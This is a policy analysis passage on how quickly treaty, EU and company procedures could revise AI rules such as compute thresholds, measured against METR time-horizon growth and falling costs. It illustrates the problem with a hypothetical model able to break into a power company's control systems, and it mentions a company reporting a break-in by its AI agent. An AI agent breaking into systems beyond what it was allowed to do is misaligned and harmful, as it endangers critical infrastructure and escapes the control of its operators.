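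## How long each procedure would take for an AI rule

Even if the leading AI states joined a treaty and let other members help revise it, AI systems would keep improving while each revision went through its legal steps. Existing treaties show how many months those steps take. METR's time horizons provide the most widely used estimate of how much AI improves in that time.

### How METR measures the pace

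Bloom, Broadley and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

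The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people. Models usually finish several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

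Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). The newer figure of 3.6 months comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, growth over *m* months is:

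2^(*m* ÷ 3.6)

This gives about 10-fold growth in 12 months and 100-fold in 24.

The tasks are cleaner than most real work. They mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The people METR timed also came to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. In its latest update, METR added tasks that require more judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

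In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on AI use inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat 27 hours as the amount of ordinary office work a model can take over.

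The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time would put a year's growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The true doubling time could also be different if METR timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

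### How quickly a new ability becomes cheap

METR measures what the best models can do, but a treaty would also have to deal with how many people can afford to use a dangerous ability once it exists. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

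Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The steepest fall would come while a treaty conference was still working on its response. Even at the average rate, a task that cost $1,000 when governments first saw the danger would cost about $21 after 18 months.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price falls ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. These prices reflect competition between companies as well as technical progress. Evidence from consumer hardware also suggests that capable models are becoming cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If a revision takes longer than that, people may already have models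 at home that match the frontier models from when the revision began, and a new limit on training would not remove them.

### Which duties go out of date first

Thresholds based on training computation probably go out of date fastest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most AI-specific thresholds were of this kind in January 2025. The best-known examples were 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. The EU figure had not changed in the official text of July 2026.

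The lowest estimate cited in *The Closing Window* (2026) is that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, would take only about 8 × 10²³ by December 2026. That is less than a tenth of the computation at which the EU's extra duties begin.

Lowering the threshold would solve only part of the problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches duties to inference, the computation used to run a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two other gaps. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, known as distillation, or fine-tune an existing model for a new purpose, typically with less than 1 per cent of the original training computation.

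Tests named in a treaty would also soon go out of date. Most of the tasks in METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less (METR 2026). By May 2026, METR was using a larger set of tasks but warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it reported results on harder tasks. If a treaty had adopted METR's March 2025 tasks as its official test, the parties would have needed a replacement within about 14 months.

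A capability threshold can last longer if the drafters describe the ability in words, such as being able to attack a power grid without human help. Officials would still need a test to identify models with that ability, and they would have to replace the test as models improved. The right threshold could also change, because an ability that is dangerous today may matter less once power companies have repaired the flaws it exploits.

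Duties to report incidents, admit inspectors and keep people in control go out of date much more slowly, because they depend less on how capable the models are. A company can report a break-in by its AI agent within three days whether the agent's time horizon is one hour or 1,000 hours. Some details would still need revising. For example, inspectors who visited only large data centres would miss dangerous training if it became possible on a few chips. A duty of human control might need no new wording for decades, but governments would have to decide what it required of someone supervising hundreds of agents at once.

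### A dangerous ability just below the threshold

A hypothetical treaty regulates models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. On 1 January, a government laboratory shows that a model trained with 8 × 10²³ operations can break into a power company's control systems without human help. The rules do not apply to this model, so the treaty's members want to lower the threshold.

This section assumes that repeating the test and writing a proposal takes two months. That is fairly quick, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for an ordinary time-horizon evaluation, and the UN's scientific panel took about two months to publish its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The section also assumes that a yearly conference meets every November, and that a conference held every two years met last November.

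If the threshold is in the treaty's main text, the parties can adopt an amendment in month 10. It would take effect in month 21 if governments ratified it as quickly as they ratified the Paris Agreement. At the pace of the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, the whole process would take almost nine years.

A conference that meets every two years, like the one on tobacco, would next meet in month 22. It could adopt a non-binding guideline then. A binding amendment adopted at that meeting would take effect in month 33, again assuming countries ratified it as quickly as they did the Paris Agreement. If the parties asked for a report first, as they did on e-cigarettes, the conference could not adopt even the guideline until month 46.

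Under an ozone-style adjustment, the November vote binds everyone about eight months later, in month 18. As in the lorane example, a later test could come after the deadline for that year's meeting. If the laboratory had found the danger on 1 July, the change would have taken 24 months.

Under the chemical weapons procedure, the waiting periods of 90, 90 and 180 days would end in month 14 if no one objected. One objection would send the proposal to the November conference and add about two months. A standing council with power to change the threshold, like those in the MIRI drafts, could vote within days of receiving the proposal, so the new threshold could become binding in month two.

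| Procedure | Months if all goes smoothly | Growth in time horizon | Months in an earlier case | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-style amendment | 21 | 57-fold | 107, at the Doha pace | Too long to extrapolate |
| Two-yearly conference, then ratification | 33 | 570-fold | No binding rule on e-cigarettes since 2010 | – |
| Ozone-style adjustment | 18 | 32-fold | 18 for HCFCs | 32-fold |
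| Chemical-weapons-style listing | 14 | 15-fold | 27 for Novichoks | 180-fold |
| Council vote | 2 | 1.5-fold | None | – |

The HCFC figure starts when the ozone parties put their question to the experts, and the Novichok figure starts with the attack in Salisbury. The chemical weapons procedure is faster as written but was slower in practice, mainly because the proposal came late and Russia objected.

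If the best models had a horizon of 27 hours on the day of the test, their horizon would be about 40 hours by the council vote and about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the time an ozone-style adjustment took effect. The council spends nearly all its two months on checking the evidence and drafting, so it could save more time by preparing tests in advance than by voting faster.

### Why these figures are not forecasts

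The formula stops making sense over long periods. For the 107 months in the table, it gives growth of nearly 900 million-fold. A 27-hour horizon would become almost three million years, and nobody could time a person on a task that long.

Even over 18 months, growth depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time returned to seven months, growth would be about 6-fold instead of 32-fold. It could also become shorter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, growth would be about 1,000-fold.

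Governments would struggle to judge which rate to plan for. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This uncertainty matters less when the procedure is short. Over the council's two months, the same three doubling times give 1.2-fold to 2.2-fold growth.

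A tenfold increase in the horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units like those on a thermometer. Progress may also vary between subjects. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

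The growth figures are useful as a warning that the parties would be regulating systems very different from the ones they had studied, but a horizon 32 times as long does not make AI 32 times as dangerous. If breaking into a power company takes a skilled person 40 hours, the danger rises sharply as models become able to do that task. Further growth in the horizon may add little to that threat, though it may create others. The risk also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and whether defenders use similar models to repair the flaws first.

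### How quickly the EU and companies can revise their rules

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act already requires the European Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which lets it change part of a law without a full legislative process.

Under *Chapter XI* of the Act, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the change within three months or extend that period by another three. If both say earlier that they will not object, the change can take effect sooner.

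In the imagined case, the Commission might need three months for consultation and drafting after the two months of checking. The new threshold would take effect in month 8, or month 11 if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. By then, the time horizon would have grown about 5-fold or 8-fold, respectively, less than under any of the smooth treaty procedures except the council vote. The full law took three years to pass and will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

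A treaty could copy the limits on this power as well as its speed. The Commission holds the power for five years from August 2024, with automatic renewal unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can withdraw it at any time. Governments might give an AI council more freedom if they could take it back without leaving the treaty. But EU members already accept binding majority votes on many subjects, while the United States and China do not.

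*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents the EU power as a model for revising thresholds quickly. The 10²⁵ figure has not changed, however, which shows that a fast procedure can go unused. The Commission may have had good reasons to wait, such as wanting the threshold to catch only the largest models.

The Commission can also apply the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, to a particular model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This decision does not have to go through the three-month objection period. In the imagined case, it would cover the dangerous model without changing the threshold. An AI treaty could give its council a similar power, though governments would resist it more strongly if it let the council ban models rather than impose duties on them.

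Companies can revise their own safety frameworks even faster, because only their management has to agree. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. OpenAI took longer. It published its first version in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. In the imagined case, the developer could restrict its model on the day of the test.

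A company can loosen its rules just as fast. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. European regulation puts some outside pressure on companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the EU's code must describe in their frameworks who oversees, manages, monitors and checks the most serious risks. A treaty could likewise require every developer to have such a framework and leave the details to each company, but the details would then vary.

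### Setting a threshold with room to spare

Drafters can reduce the effect of delay by setting the threshold lower than current evidence requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues for monitoring more computing power from the start. If training became three times as efficient each year, training that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

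The required margin depends on how long the threshold has to last. If the computation needed for an ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the threshold should be no higher than:

computation needed now ÷ *g*^(months ÷ 12)

The months run from the test until the next revision could take effect, which for the ozone-style procedure means 18 months for the first change and another 12 until the next. With a threefold yearly gain, the parties should set the threshold at about 5 × 10²² operations. If they chose 5 × 10²³ instead, to cover only the model in the test, developers could reproduce that model's ability with about 1.5 × 10²³ operations by the day the rule took effect.

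A council that could revise the threshold every three months would have to look only five months ahead, and could set it at about 5 × 10²³. At MIRI's estimate of a 60-fold yearly gain, the council's threshold would fall to about 1.5 × 10²³ and the ozone-style threshold to about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is low enough to cover the kind of language models developers were training in 2018. Under a slow procedure, governments would therefore have to settle a scientific dispute about future progress before they could choose a sensible margin.

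A wide margin would also cover many harmless models. That is tolerable if developers only have to notify a regulator and run a test, but much harder to defend if the treaty bans the models. The EU's threshold creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A treaty could combine a low threshold with a similar presumption, and let its council lift the restrictions on models that passed a safety test. Delay would then keep safe models restricted for too long instead of leaving dangerous ones unregulated. Companies would dislike having to prove safety, and states with large AI industries would probably resist on their behalf.

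A threshold that falls automatically by a formula could remove the delay in the imagined case. If the treaty had set it at 10²⁴ operations two years earlier and it had fallen to a third of its value each year, it would now be about 1.1 × 10²³, and the treaty would have covered the dangerous model before anyone tested it. But the formula would not help if the developer had produced the ability by fine-tuning a small model or running it for longer.

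A general duty could cover that gap, as the ban on chemical weapons covered Novichoks before governments listed them. If members had already promised to block the release of any model known to be able to attack critical infrastructure, they could act under national law as soon as they confirmed the test result. They would still need to revise the threshold to cover similar models that nobody had tested.
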